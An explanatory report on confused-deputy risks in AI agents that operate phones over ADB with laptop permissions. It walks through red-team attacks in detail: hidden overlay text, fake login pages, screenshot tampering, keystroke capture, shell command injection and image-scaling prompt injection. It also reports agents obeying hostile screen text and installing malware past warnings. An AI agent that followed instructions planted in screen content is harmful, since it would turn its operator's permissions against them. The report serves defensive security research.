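# The confused deputy problem in AI agents that read a phone screen and act with a computer's permissions

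## What a confused deputy is, and how a laptop agent operates a phone

A confused deputy is a program that has been tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The term comes from computer security, where it has long described compilers, web browsers and file servers. It now also describes AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The agents in this report run on a laptop with their owner's permissions. They do tasks for the owner by reading the screen of a connected phone and tapping and typing on it. But the screen also shows content from other people, such as app developers, advertisers and anyone who sends the owner a message. If one of these people gets the agent to do something on the laptop that they could not do themselves, the agent has become a confused deputy.

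### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, coined the term "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" of events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used, which it wrote to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

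SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license, and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing information with debugging output. Hardy doesn't give the customer's motive, but the result would have been the same whatever it was.

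It is hard to say which piece of software was at fault. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler each time a new one appeared. The code was correct until the staff granted the license, which they did without changing the compiler.

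Changing the operating system's rules didn't solve the problem either. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission created a hole in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It should use the license to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output. The compiler's code handled the two jobs in separate places, but a request to open a file had no field for stating whose authority it relied on. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, so that a request to open BILL on the customer's authority would fail, as it should. The repair did not generalize, because some programs turned out to need more than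 two authorities and permissions governed more than files.

### Ambient authority, access lists and capabilities

The compiler had the right to write in SYSX, but it used that right for the wrong purpose. It could do so because the right applied without anyone invoking it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority: authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. File access works this way on Unix, and still does on ordinary laptops. A program names the file it wants and presents no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which account the program runs under.

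Ambient authority usually relies on an access-control list, a record stored with each resource that names the accounts or programs allowed to use it. The main alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and grants the right to use it. Textbooks often present the two as views of one table, with a row for each user and a column for each file. A column is a file's access-control list, and a row is a user's set of capabilities.

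Miller and colleagues think this equivalence is a myth because access lists separate a file's name from the right to use it. A program such as the compiler can take a name from anyone and unknowingly apply its own right to that file. A capability combines the name and the right, so whoever designates a file also supplies the permission to use it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove formally that access-list and capability systems are fundamentally different.

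In a capability system, the staff who install the Tymshare compiler give it a capability to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to an output file instead of a file name. The customer has no capability to BILL, so cannot give the compiler one. The compiler writes statistics using the capability it received at installation and debugging output using the one the customer supplied. Nobody has to write a rule about SYSX, and the compiler does not need any file names. Unix has something similar in the file descriptor, a handle that a program receives for a file that is already open.

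Miller and colleagues point out that a program with separate keys can still become confused if it tries each key on a locked door until one fits. To avoid this, the program has to remember which key it received for which purpose. This is easy for a compiler, because a programmer settles it once in the code, but much harder for an agent whose next step comes from a language model.

### How the agent operates the phone

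A mobile agent is an AI agent that operates a phone. Most mobile agents run on a separate computer, as noted in *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which presents one that runs on the phone itself. In this report, the host is that separate computer, whether a laptop, desktop or server, although *Coati* uses "host" for the phone. The operator is the person who gives the agent its task and whose account it runs under.

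The computer usually connects to the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool Google provides for app developers. According to Android Developers' *Android Debug Bridge (adb)*, it has three parts: a client on the computer that issues commands, a background server on the same computer that manages connections, and a program on the phone that runs the commands. To connect by cable, the operator turns on USB debugging in a settings menu that Android hides by default, then unlocks the phone and accepts the computer's cryptographic key. The computer can then capture the screen, copy files in both directions, install apps, grant them permissions and run commands in the phone's command shell.

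The operator's approval covers the whole computer rather than a particular program or task, so any ADB client on it can send commands to the phone. This makes ADB a second case of ambient authority, alongside the operator's account on the computer.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) successfully attacked five open-source mobile agents. Their paper, *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, describes the following working cycle, which all five share.

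1. The operator types a task into the agent on the host, for example to look up a train from Tokyo to Osaka. The agent keeps this text for the whole run.
2. The agent asks the phone for a screenshot over ADB.
3. The phone captures its screen and the image travels to the host. In most of the five agents the phone saves a file, which the host then copies; one agent streams the image directly. Some agents also fetch a structured list of the buttons and text fields on the screen.
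4. The agent sends the image to a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text together and produces text. Numbered boxes often mark the parts of the screen that respond to touch. The task and a record of earlier actions go along with the image.
5. The VLM returns an action in a fixed format, such as "tap element 3" or "type hello".
6. Software on the host turns this into an ADB command and sends it to the phone.
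7. The phone carries out the command, the screen changes, and the agent takes a new screenshot. The cycle ends when the VLM reports that the task is complete, when an error stops it, or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Recent agents follow this pattern. At each step, the agent in *Imagine to Act* (2026) receives a screenshot, the goal and a history of its progress, and returns one action from a set of eight. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) instead tests general coding agents that work without the screen. They type ADB commands and read the text output, so a job that takes a screen-reading agent many taps may take three short commands. The coding agents still read file names and messages, many of which other people wrote.

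These systems work well enough for people to want to use them. Ying and colleagues report that Coati succeeded 86.5% of the time on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks. Artemis, the strongest open-source agent they compared it with, succeeded 77.6% of the time with the same kind of access to the phone.

Steps 4 and 6 matter most for what follows. In step 4, the VLM receives the operator's words and everything on the screen together. In step 6, a program on the host reads the VLM's output and executes it. The permissions belong to that program, not to the VLM, which only produces text.

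### Who may do what

Before the operator adds an agent, the boundaries between the parties are fairly clear, and Android enforces many of them on the phone. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that the system gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, and that the kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps the apps apart. By default, one app cannot read another's data, and it cannot dial the phone without permission. Someone who only sends a message has less access than an app, because a message runs no code.

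| Party | On the phone | On the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Use every app and account, change settings, approve a computer for debugging | Run programs; read, change and send whatever the account can reach |
| Author of an installed app | Run code inside that app's sandbox, with the permissions the operator granted; draw the app's screens | Nothing |
| Author of a message, web page or advertisement | Put words and pictures where an app will display them | Nothing |
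| Owner of the laptop's files and accounts (usually the operator) | Nothing in that role | Decide who may use them |
| The agent, before the operator starts it | Nothing | Nothing |

"Nothing" in the last column refers only to what the phone gives these people. An app's author may also have a program on the laptop, but its permissions are granted separately. The owner has a separate row because on a work laptop, an employee who starts an agent gives it access to the employer's files.

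Once the operator starts the agent, the bottom row changes completely. The agent's process receives its host privileges, usually everything the operator's account may do. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about coding agents, which can open command shells, rewrite directories and make network connections under the operator's identity. An agent that only operates a phone needs far less, perhaps only the right to run the ADB client and call a model. It tends to get the rest anyway, because a laptop gives any program the privileges of the user who starts it. An operator who wants a receipt moved from a chat to an expenses folder will also give the agent access to files on purpose.

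App and message authors still have no permissions on the laptop, but a program that does have permissions there now reads what they write.

Prompt injection is content that a model was meant to treat as data but follows as an instruction. The form at issue on a phone screen is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the AI system and only leaves text where the system will read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the hypothetical example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview.

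### The agent in the compiler's place

Almost every part of Hardy's story has a counterpart in the phone and laptop setup. The agent is the compiler. Whoever wrote the text on the screen is the customer, who lacks permission to touch the target and can only supply words. The agent's host privileges are the home files license, and any file or account on the laptop can be BILL. When the agent acts on the text, the laptop's operating system checks the operator's account, finds that the operator has permission, and allows the action, just as Tymshare's system found the compiler's license. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) lists four conditions for the pattern: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. All four can hold here, provided that text on a screen counts as a request.

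*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) says the problem has returned because the party that asks for a task, the component that chooses an action and the process that holds the credentials may all be different. The paper adds that a resource the agent has permission to use, such as an email inbox, can also be a source of hostile text. The same is true of a phone screen.

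The agent's case differs from Tymshare's, mostly in ways that make it worse. Tymshare's customer ran the compiler himself, whereas the author of a message runs nothing and may not know that an agent exists. The operator starts the agent and, like Tymshare's staff, gives it its excess permission. The customer could choose only a file name, which went in a slot the compiler's programmers had provided. Text on a screen has no such slot, and if the model follows it, the message's author may choose the whole action.

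Hegelich and colleagues apply Hardy's idea of two masters to agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever content it last retrieved. Hardy's compiler had separate code for each master's work and lacked only a way to tell the operating system which master it was serving, which a capability would have provided. An agent could hold separate capabilities for the phone and for the laptop's files, but it would still have to work out whose purpose each capability should serve from a single prompt containing both the operator's task and a stranger's message.

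## How text on a phone screen has become a command on the laptop

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed that a laptop can run text from a phone screen as a command. An ordinary app displayed text to an agent, the agent's model copied the text into an action, and the laptop ran part of that action as a command. The app's developer had no account on the laptop and no program running there.

The study describes seven attacks, each of which worked against most of the agents. Some of the attacks never reach the laptop, and the trials did not all measure the same thing, so each attack's success rate needs to be interpreted separately.

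### The attacker, the phones and the frameworks

The attacker wrote an app that is already on the phone. The app runs inside Android's sandbox and holds only permissions that ordinary apps can request. Nobody has rooted the phone, which would give programs full control of the system.

Zhang and colleagues wrote one Android app of about 2,500 lines that carries out all seven attacks. They ran it on a Google Pixel 4 with Android 14 and a Motorola Moto G100 with Android 15. The agents ran on a Windows 11 laptop.

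The five agents were AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. All are open-source frameworks that anyone can download, run and build on. By January 2026 they had more than 37,000 stars combined on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough sign of how many developers were interested.

Each framework ran with the model its documentation recommends or a close substitute. AppAgent, AppAgentX and MobA used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Mobile-Agent-v3 used Alibaba's Qwen3-VL because no hosted service offered the model it was designed for. Open-AutoGLM used AutoGLM-Phone, a small model built to operate phones. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the researchers ran each attack 20 times per agent.

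### Attacks on what the agent sees

Three of the attacks change what is on the screen when the agent looks at it.

The simplest method uses nearly transparent text. Android lets an app with the right permission draw a layer over whatever app is open, which is how some chat apps show floating bubbles. The malicious app writes on such a layer at very low opacity. A person doesn't notice the text, but the screenshot records the slight change in each pixel, and a model can read the words from it.

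Another attack puts text in parts of the screen image that are physically hidden. Most recent phones have rounded corners and a notch or hole for the camera, but Android still composes a full rectangular picture, and the screenshot contains all of it. On the Pixel 4, a hidden corner has room for a short command. The operator cannot see text there, yet all five agents read it. Zhang and colleagues know of no straightforward software fix. An agent can blank out the corners before it passes the image to the model, but they regard this as a workaround.

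The third attack is a fake login page. Suppose the operator asks the agent to pay a bill in WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app, and includes the password in the request. The malicious app detects when WeChat opens by using Android's accessibility service, which is meant for screen readers and reports what is happening in other apps. It then covers WeChat with a copy of the login page. The agent types the password into the copy, which sends it to the attacker and disappears, leaving the real WeChat on the screen.

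All five agents entered the credentials in all 20 trials without showing any suspicion. People fall for fake login pages too, but someone who logged in yesterday might wonder why they have to log in again.

### Attacks on the channels the agent uses

The other four attacks exploit the way screenshots, typed text and commands travel between the phone and the laptop.

Four of the five frameworks save each screenshot in the phone's shared storage, where an app with permission to use that storage can alter it before the laptop copies it. The app can find the file easily because the frameworks' public code shows how they name their screenshots. The model then receives an image that never appeared on the screen. The attack worked in 19 or 20 of 20 trials on each of the four. MobA streams its screenshots directly to the laptop, so there is no file to alter.

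Two attacks capture what the agent types. ADB's own typing command handles plain English text but not, for example, Chinese characters. Some frameworks therefore install a helper keyboard on the phone and send it text as a broadcast, an Android message that other apps can register to receive. The malicious app registers and gets a copy without needing any permission.

Open-AutoGLM sends all its text by broadcast. MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 use the broadcast only for characters that the ADB command cannot handle. The researchers therefore gave the agents a calendar task that combined a name in such characters with an account number. The attack succeeded in 20 of 20 trials on all three frameworks, but an operator who works only in English would expose much less through MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3. AppAgent and AppAgentX were immune because they never use the broadcast.

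Using the second way of listening, the malicious app captured the private text in 20 of 20 trials on all five frameworks. Android notifies accessibility services whenever the text in a field changes, and according to Zhang and colleagues this includes the plain text of passwords. The phone's owner has to switch on the accessibility service for that app, but malware disguised as a useful tool has often persuaded people to do this.

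These two attacks are serious breaches of privacy, but they don't make the agent a confused deputy, because the attacker learns what the agent types without getting it to do anything. Only the remaining attack, command injection, lets the app's author use the operator's permissions on the laptop.

### From typed text to a laptop command

Command injection depends on the laptop's shell, the program that interprets command lines. A shell gives some punctuation a special meaning. For instance, certain characters end one command and start another.

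To type a message on the phone, the model returns an action containing the text. The vulnerable frameworks then join the name of the ADB program, the instruction to type, and the model's text into a single line, which they pass to the laptop's shell. The programmers meant the model's text only to be typed on the phone, but nothing in the line marks it as text rather than part of a command. If it contains punctuation that ends a command, the shell runs everything before that punctuation as an ADB command and everything after it as a separate command on the laptop.

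That second command has the operator's permissions, so it could read or delete files, or download and start another program.

In this attack, two programs treat data as instructions. The model puts a stranger's words from the screen into an action, and the shell then runs part of that action as a command. The attack requires both errors. The words would never reach the shell if the model ignored them. If the framework kept the text separate from the command, which is easy to do, the phone would only type odd characters into a chat.

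In the trials, the injected command opened the Windows Calculator, which is a traditional, harmless way to prove that an attack works. The Calculator opened in 20 of 20 trials on AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA.

The attack failed on Open-AutoGLM because the agent first converts the text to Base64, an encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, none of which ends a command on the laptop. But Base64 is not encryption, and Open-AutoGLM types by sending the encoded text in a broadcast that other apps on the phone can receive and decode.

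Open-AutoGLM may have a different weakness on the laptop. In *Open-AutoGLM (Secure Fork)*, a modified version of the project, DmitrL-dev states that the original runs the model's replies as program code. Anyone who took over the model's server or intercepted its traffic could then run commands on the operator's computer. The claim comes from one developer with a rival version, and the original may have changed since. If the claim is right, resisting command injection through typed text is not enough to protect the computer that runs Open-AutoGLM.

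The mistake also appears to extend beyond these five projects. In 2026, JasonOA888 reported in *fix(security): prevent shell injection in ADB operator* that UI-TARS-desktop, an agent program from ByteDance, puts the text it is about to type directly into a shell command. The report included a proposed fix, which was still awaiting a decision in June.

The results for all seven attacks were as follows.

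| Attack | Permission the app needs | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly transparent text | Draw over other apps | A model read a neutral phrase | 18 to 20 of 20 on each of six models |
| Text in hidden screen areas | Draw over other apps | The agent recognized a short command | Worked on all five frameworks |
| Fake login page | Accessibility service | The agent tried to enter credentials | 20 of 20 on all five |
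| Altered screenshot | Shared storage | A model read added text or recognized an added icon | 19 or 20 of 20 on four; MobA immune |
| Listening to broadcasts | None | The app captured private text | 20 of 20 on three; AppAgent and AppAgentX immune |
| Listening through accessibility | Accessibility service | The app captured private text | 20 of 20 on all five |
| Command injection | None of its own, but the text must first reach the model | Calculator opened on the laptop | 20 of 20 on four; Open-AutoGLM immune |

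Every framework was open to at least six of the seven, and Mobile-Agent-v3 to all of them.

### The combined case against AppAgent

Zhang and colleagues also combined several attacks to show how an app confined to the phone could reach the laptop during a routine task. The operator asks AppAgent to open WeChat and send a message to Alice. The attack then runs as follows.

1. The malicious app draws a nearly transparent notice on the screen, worded to look like a message from the system. It asks for a pause before the next screenshot. The model believes it and waits, which gives the app more time for the next step.
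2. AppAgent reaches the chat, and the phone saves a screenshot. Before the laptop copies the file, the app adds a line to the picture saying that the message should contain different text.
3. The model reads the altered picture and returns an action that types the attacker's text.
4. AppAgent's software joins that text into an ADB command. The laptop's shell splits it in two and runs the second part on the laptop.

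The injected command wrote the name of the current folder to a new file. This did no damage, but it proved that the app's author could make the laptop run a command of their choice.

Antipov's (2026) news article, *Прозрачность 2% — и телефон взломан*, describes the combined attack and presents the opening of Calculator as its demonstration, but that demonstration comes from the separate command-injection trials. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate for those trials. They also describe a successful run of the combined attack but give no rate for it.

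In the combined case, the malicious app needed permission to draw over other apps and to use shared storage. Ordinary apps can get both permissions, but an app with neither could not have carried out this version of the attack. This qualifies the claim in the paper's summary that a malicious app can achieve command execution "even without any privilege permissions".

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similar attack might not need a malicious app. An attacker could hide instructions in a picture, as color differences too small for people to notice, and send it through a messaging app. If the operator's agent took a screenshot while the picture was open, the model would receive the instructions. Anyone able to send the operator a picture could then attempt the attack, and that is a far larger group than the developers of installed apps.

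There is less evidence for this version. All six models the researchers tested could detect text and icons hidden in this way, although AutoGLM-Phone needed stronger color differences than the others. The researchers did not report sending such a picture through a messaging service and having an agent act on it. Messaging services usually compress pictures, which tends to discard fine color detail first, so the hidden text might be lost.

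### Reading an instruction and obeying it

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on nearly transparent text, at five levels of opacity between 2% and 20%. The models read the text in 596 of 600 trials. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time. Qwen3-VL-Plus missed it once and AutoGLM-Phone three times, all at 5% opacity or below.

But the text was a neutral phrase that asked for nothing, so the trials show that these models can read words people can't see, but not how often a model would obey hidden instructions. The trials of two other attacks, which the paper classes as ways to inject instructions, didn't measure obedience either. Text in the hidden corners counted as a success if the agent recognized a command, and an altered screenshot did if the model read the added text or identified an added icon.

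The command-injection trials give stronger evidence that models act on what they read. Calculator could open only if the model put the attacker's text into a typing action, and this happened in all 80 trials on the four vulnerable frameworks. Still, copying text from a screen into a message is a smaller step than abandoning the operator's task for a new one, because agents routinely copy text for good reasons. In the combined case, the model went further by obeying a false notice and changing what the operator had asked it to send. That result comes from one framework running GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

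An earlier study, *Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (2025), measured obedience more directly. It reports more than 2,000 trials in which mobile agents met hostile content such as fraudulent advertisements, each paired with a harmless trial. An agent that completes the harmless task and rejects the hostile content has resisted the attack, whereas one that fails both may just be bad at using a phone.

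Most agents acted on the fraudulent advertisements more than 60% of the time. The figure was above 90% for hostile content on full-screen pages that appear while an app is in use. Because these attacks used content that anyone could see and the harm stayed on the phone, the figures can't be combined with those from July. They are still evidence that agents often act on the hostile text they read.

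The July study's main assumption is that the malicious app is already installed. Zhang and colleagues accept that people who use only well-vetted app stores face less risk. But in the earlier study's 2025 trials, advanced agents installed malware more than 90% of the time, even when this meant dismissing system warnings. An agent might therefore install the app that later attacks it.

None of these results measure how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues say their trials show that the attacks are possible, not how common they are. Their samples are also small. If an attack succeeds in 20 of 20 independent trials, the true success rate under the same conditions could be as low as about 86%, at 95% confidence. It could be lower still with other phones, apps and tasks.

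A larger test would not necessarily settle the matter. *MobileProbe* (2026) points out that existing security tests for mobile agents usually plant an attack at one fixed point in one fixed task. If an agent takes another route, it never encounters the attack, and the test records it as safe. *MobileProbe* instead chooses the place and content of the attack according to the route each agent takes. The problem affects the July study less because its app reacts to the agent, for example by waiting until WeChat opens. But any estimate of how often attacks succeed in daily use will have to account for it.

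### Causes the researchers give

Zhang and colleagues attribute the seven attacks to three causes. One is that agents trust the screen to show accurately what the phone is doing, although any app with the right permission can change it. Another is that Android does not fully separate apps. They can draw over one another, share storage, receive the same broadcasts and, through the accessibility service, watch what happens elsewhere on the phone.

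The last cause is the use of ADB. The researchers find no flaw in the tool itself, but the frameworks use this debugging aid as the everyday connection between an agent and a phone, which removes boundaries that Android normally keeps for users.

The researchers conclude from this that the weaknesses are "fundamental architectural flaws" rather than simple programming errors. The results support this better for some attacks than for others. The attacks on what the agent sees worked on all five frameworks, and no setting or coding choice in any of them helped. Three of the four channel attacks failed on at least one framework because its programmers had done something differently. The researchers also say that developers can prevent command injection entirely.

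The step that carried the attack from the phone to the laptop has a known and complete repair. Even after the developers had corrected every command, the model could still accept a stranger's text as part of its task, and that earlier step has no such repair.

### Agents outside the study

The researchers describe the five open-source frameworks as research prototypes. Commercial agents may have unpublished defenses. iPhones also need separate study, partly because Apple does not let apps draw over one another in the way several of these attacks require.

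According to *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (2026), agents that phone makers build into their devices, such as ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant and Honor's YOYO, capture the screen and send taps through private parts of the operating system, using permissions that only approved software can hold. They do not depend on ADB, so the attacks on saved screenshots and on commands built for ADB should not carry over in the same form. The paper argues that these agents still share the basic weakness because they too treat the screen as their main source of information, though the July trials can't confirm this.

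The study also did not test general-purpose agents that control a phone from a computer, which are more relevant to the laptop. Legouge (2026), in *Ce projet de Google transforme votre smartphone Android en terrain de jeu*, reports on Google's ARTEMIS project, which lets Claude, Codex and OpenClaw operate a real Android phone. They connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give an AI assistant access to tools.

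An agent of this kind may already have permission to run commands and edit files on the laptop, because its operator uses it for programming or office work. Hostile text on the phone could then reach the laptop just by getting the model to use a tool that the operator had deliberately provided, without a badly built ADB command. The July study demonstrates an attack through a software flaw but does not establish how often this more direct attack would work.

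### Disclosure and repairs

Zhang and colleagues tried to warn the developers before publishing. They first contacted companies connected with the projects, including Tencent and Alibaba. Security teams at such companies mainly handle their own products, and these open-source projects were not clearly their responsibility. The projects' GitHub pages had no private way to report a vulnerability.

The researchers therefore sent detailed reports to the projects' public contacts and to outside organizations that handle vulnerability reports. Where they could, they allowed 90 days before publication. They released their test framework but held back fully working attack code. They warned that some flaws may go unfixed if maintainers do not respond or have abandoned the code.

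According to the paper, later versions will record repairs, but its account of the disclosure lists none. Antipov, writing on 22 July, passes on the researchers' advice to developers but mentions no repair by any of the five projects. DmitrL-dev's copy of Open-AutoGLM, not the original project, replaces the code that allegedly ran model replies as a program, but that is a separate flaw.

Open-source developers often fix code without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that nothing has changed. But anyone who runs AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 or MobA should assume that command injection still works until someone has checked how their copy builds ADB commands.

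## Why a screenshot does not show who wrote what

Even with the laptop's shell secured, the model can mistake a stranger's words for part of its task, because its input doesn't record who wrote them. Security engineers use the term "provenance" for reliable information about which app, website or person produced a piece of input. The phone has some of this information while it draws the screen, but a screenshot keeps none of it.

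For example, an operator asks an agent to copy a packing list from a notes app on a phone into a file on a laptop. The phone's screen is 1080 by 2280 pixels, the same as the Pixel 4's. Just as the agent requests a screenshot, a stranger's message arrives, and its notification covers a strip 150 pixels high across the top of the notes app.

### How the phone merges its windows

Each app draws into its own blocks of memory, called buffers. According to the Android Open Source Project's *SurfaceFlinger and WindowManager*, a part of Android called WindowManager sends these buffers, along with data about each window, to another part called SurfaceFlinger, which uses that data to combine them into the picture on the display. The notification and the notes app are separate layers until SurfaceFlinger combines them into one grid of colors. Android's screen recorder, for example, receives its frames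 only after this step.

Nobody can reliably tell from a screenshot which app drew what. Suppose one app draws black text at 3% opacity over another app's white background. White has a brightness of 255, so each text pixel has a brightness of 0.97 × 255, or about 247. A single app drawing light gray could produce the same value.

Even a perfect record of the windows would not show who wrote the text in them, because one window can contain text from several people. Android's own interface usually draws a chat app's notification, using text that the app received from a stranger. A newspaper's web page may include an advertiser's text. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) make the same point about Android's accessibility data, where the name of the app that supplied a sentence does not establish who wrote it.

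### Capture, transfer and resizing

The saved screenshot contains pixels but no list of windows. It may also contain pixels that were never on the screen, because the tampering attack lets an app alter the file before the laptop copies it. Zhang and colleagues found that the app has between 50 and 500 milliseconds to do this, about 210 on average.

Software often shrinks a large screenshot before passing it to the model. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, makes each new pixel a weighted average of 16 old ones. Some new pixels along the lower edge of the notification therefore mix the stranger's message with the operator's note.

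Shrinking an image can also reveal hidden words. Resizing averages pixels but gives some much more weight than others, so an attacker can adjust those pixels to produce one picture at full size and another after resizing. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in August 2025 in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. In the demonstration, a user gives a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which is set to approve every call to its connected tools without asking the user. The smaller version of the picture contains instructions, and the assistant follows them and emails the user's calendar data to the attacker.

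The attack also worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone, on Gemini's website and on several other products. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, the interface kept showing the full-size picture, so the user never saw the version the model received.

These demonstrations used image files in which the attacker had chosen every pixel. A phone chat app will often resize a picture to fit the screen first, and that extra resize could spoil the pattern. Trail of Bits suspects that phones may be more exposed than other devices because fixed image sizes are more common on them, but it did not test an agent that shrinks phone screenshots.

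The company recommends limiting the dimensions of images instead of shrinking them, or at least showing the user exactly what the model will receive. A preview helps someone who uploads one picture, but much less when an agent takes dozens of screenshots while its operator does something else. The company's main recommendation is therefore that text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive tool call unless the user confirms it.

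### Inside the model's context

A VLM processes input as tokens, small units represented as lists of numbers. One component turns the screenshot into tokens, and the agent's software puts them in the same sequence as the operator's request. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting pictures and text, describes the input as a single sequence of visual tokens, background text and instructions.

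Some models mark where an image begins and ends. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which presents a search model rather than an agent, describes a special token on either side of each image. But these tokens enclose the whole screenshot, so they don't separate the notification from the packing list within it.

The model has no built-in rule that gives the operator's tokens authority over the rest. David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", meaning that the model predicts what comes next from everything so far. Training can make it favor the operator's request but can't guarantee that it will.

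Agents lose more information on long tasks because they discard old screenshots, which take up a lot of space in the model's context. Google's *artemis*, the phone agent that other assistants can connect to, replaces older screenshots with summaries and compresses completed steps into a searchable history.

Suppose the stranger used the notification to ask for a backup of the documents folder, and the summary reads "Packing list open; backup of documents folder needed first." The second half came from the stranger, but the agent has recorded it in its own words in its notes. ARTEMIS can look up earlier steps again, but something must first prompt the model to check the summary.

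Software can prevent this by keeping a trust label with each piece of data. *SPA* (2026) describes a design for agents that keep data from one request to the next. In that design, a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted, so a model cannot "launder" an attacker's text by rewriting it. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes an agent memory that labels each entry by the channel it arrived on. A program may give an entry a lower trust level than the program's own, but never a higher one. Both methods could carry a screenshot's label into its summary, but they leave open what that label should be.

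### The lowest-trust rule

Information-flow control is the practice of labeling data and tracking the labels as programs combine and copy it. The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Here untrusted content means anything the agent perceives that someone other than the operator could have written or drawn. A combined item takes the lowest trust level of its parts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which traces such labels to work by Denning in 1976, writes the rule as follows for an item z made from x and y:

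ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

ℓ means "the label of", and ⊔ (pronounced "join") gives the more restrictive of two labels, so T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U.

In the example, the notification covers 1080 × 150 = 162,000 of the screen's 1080 × 2280 = 2,462,400 pixels, or 6.6%. Suppose that everything else deserves trust, because the operator wrote the list and relies on the notes app. The label of the whole screenshot is still T ⊔ U = U, and it would be the same if the notification were half the size.

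This looks harsh when 93.4% of the picture is harmless, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests softer labels, which would estimate how much information an output carries from each of its inputs. But the size of a region is a poor guide to its influence on a model. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) added one line of text to pictures of documents and refined the wording by automated trial and error. The line got GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to make a tool call the attacker chose in 47% of cases each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. On all three models it worked best at the top of the picture, where phones also show notifications.

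However, the strict label severely limits what the agent can do. *Flowsh* (2026) reviews a standard policy that allows an agent to act only if the model's decision used only trusted inputs. Under this policy, the agent in the example could no longer write the packing list to the laptop once the screenshot entered the context. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) acknowledges that treating the whole screen as untrusted would make an agent useless.

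The alternative is to split the picture before labeling it. If software cut off the top 150 rows, the remaining 1080 by 2130 pixels could keep their trusted label. But the software has to get the position of the cut from a source the stranger cannot influence, such as the phone's record of its windows. If it uses the model to find the edge of the notification, the result is untrusted because it depends on the untrusted pixels.

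### Marking text, pictures and sound

When an agent's software adds outside text, such as an email, to the prompt, it can mark where that text begins and ends. Such markers don't always stop an attack. Ahn and Lee tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using app content that tried to redirect a message to the attacker. Without any defense, the attack succeeded in 10 of 10 trials. Labeling the content as untrusted cut this to 0 of 10 when the hostile instruction was blunt, but four versions with more careful wording succeeded in 10, 10, 3 and 5 of 10 trials despite the label. These success rates are for a weak model, and five commercial models never chose the attacker's target in roughly 50 trials each. The trials still show that a model can follow instructions in content marked as untrusted.

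The closest equivalent for a picture is an instruction that covers the whole image. Chen and colleagues tested several such defenses against attack images that had succeeded against the undefended models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Tell the model that text in images is data, never commands | 36 | 11 | 14 |
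| Tell the model to use a tool only if the user's message asks for it | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| Halve the picture's resolution, then restore its size | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Also supply the picture's text, between warnings not to obey it | 21 | 6 | 5 |

No defense worked well on all three models. The attackers also did not adapt their pictures to the defenses, so a determined attacker would probably do better than the results in the table.

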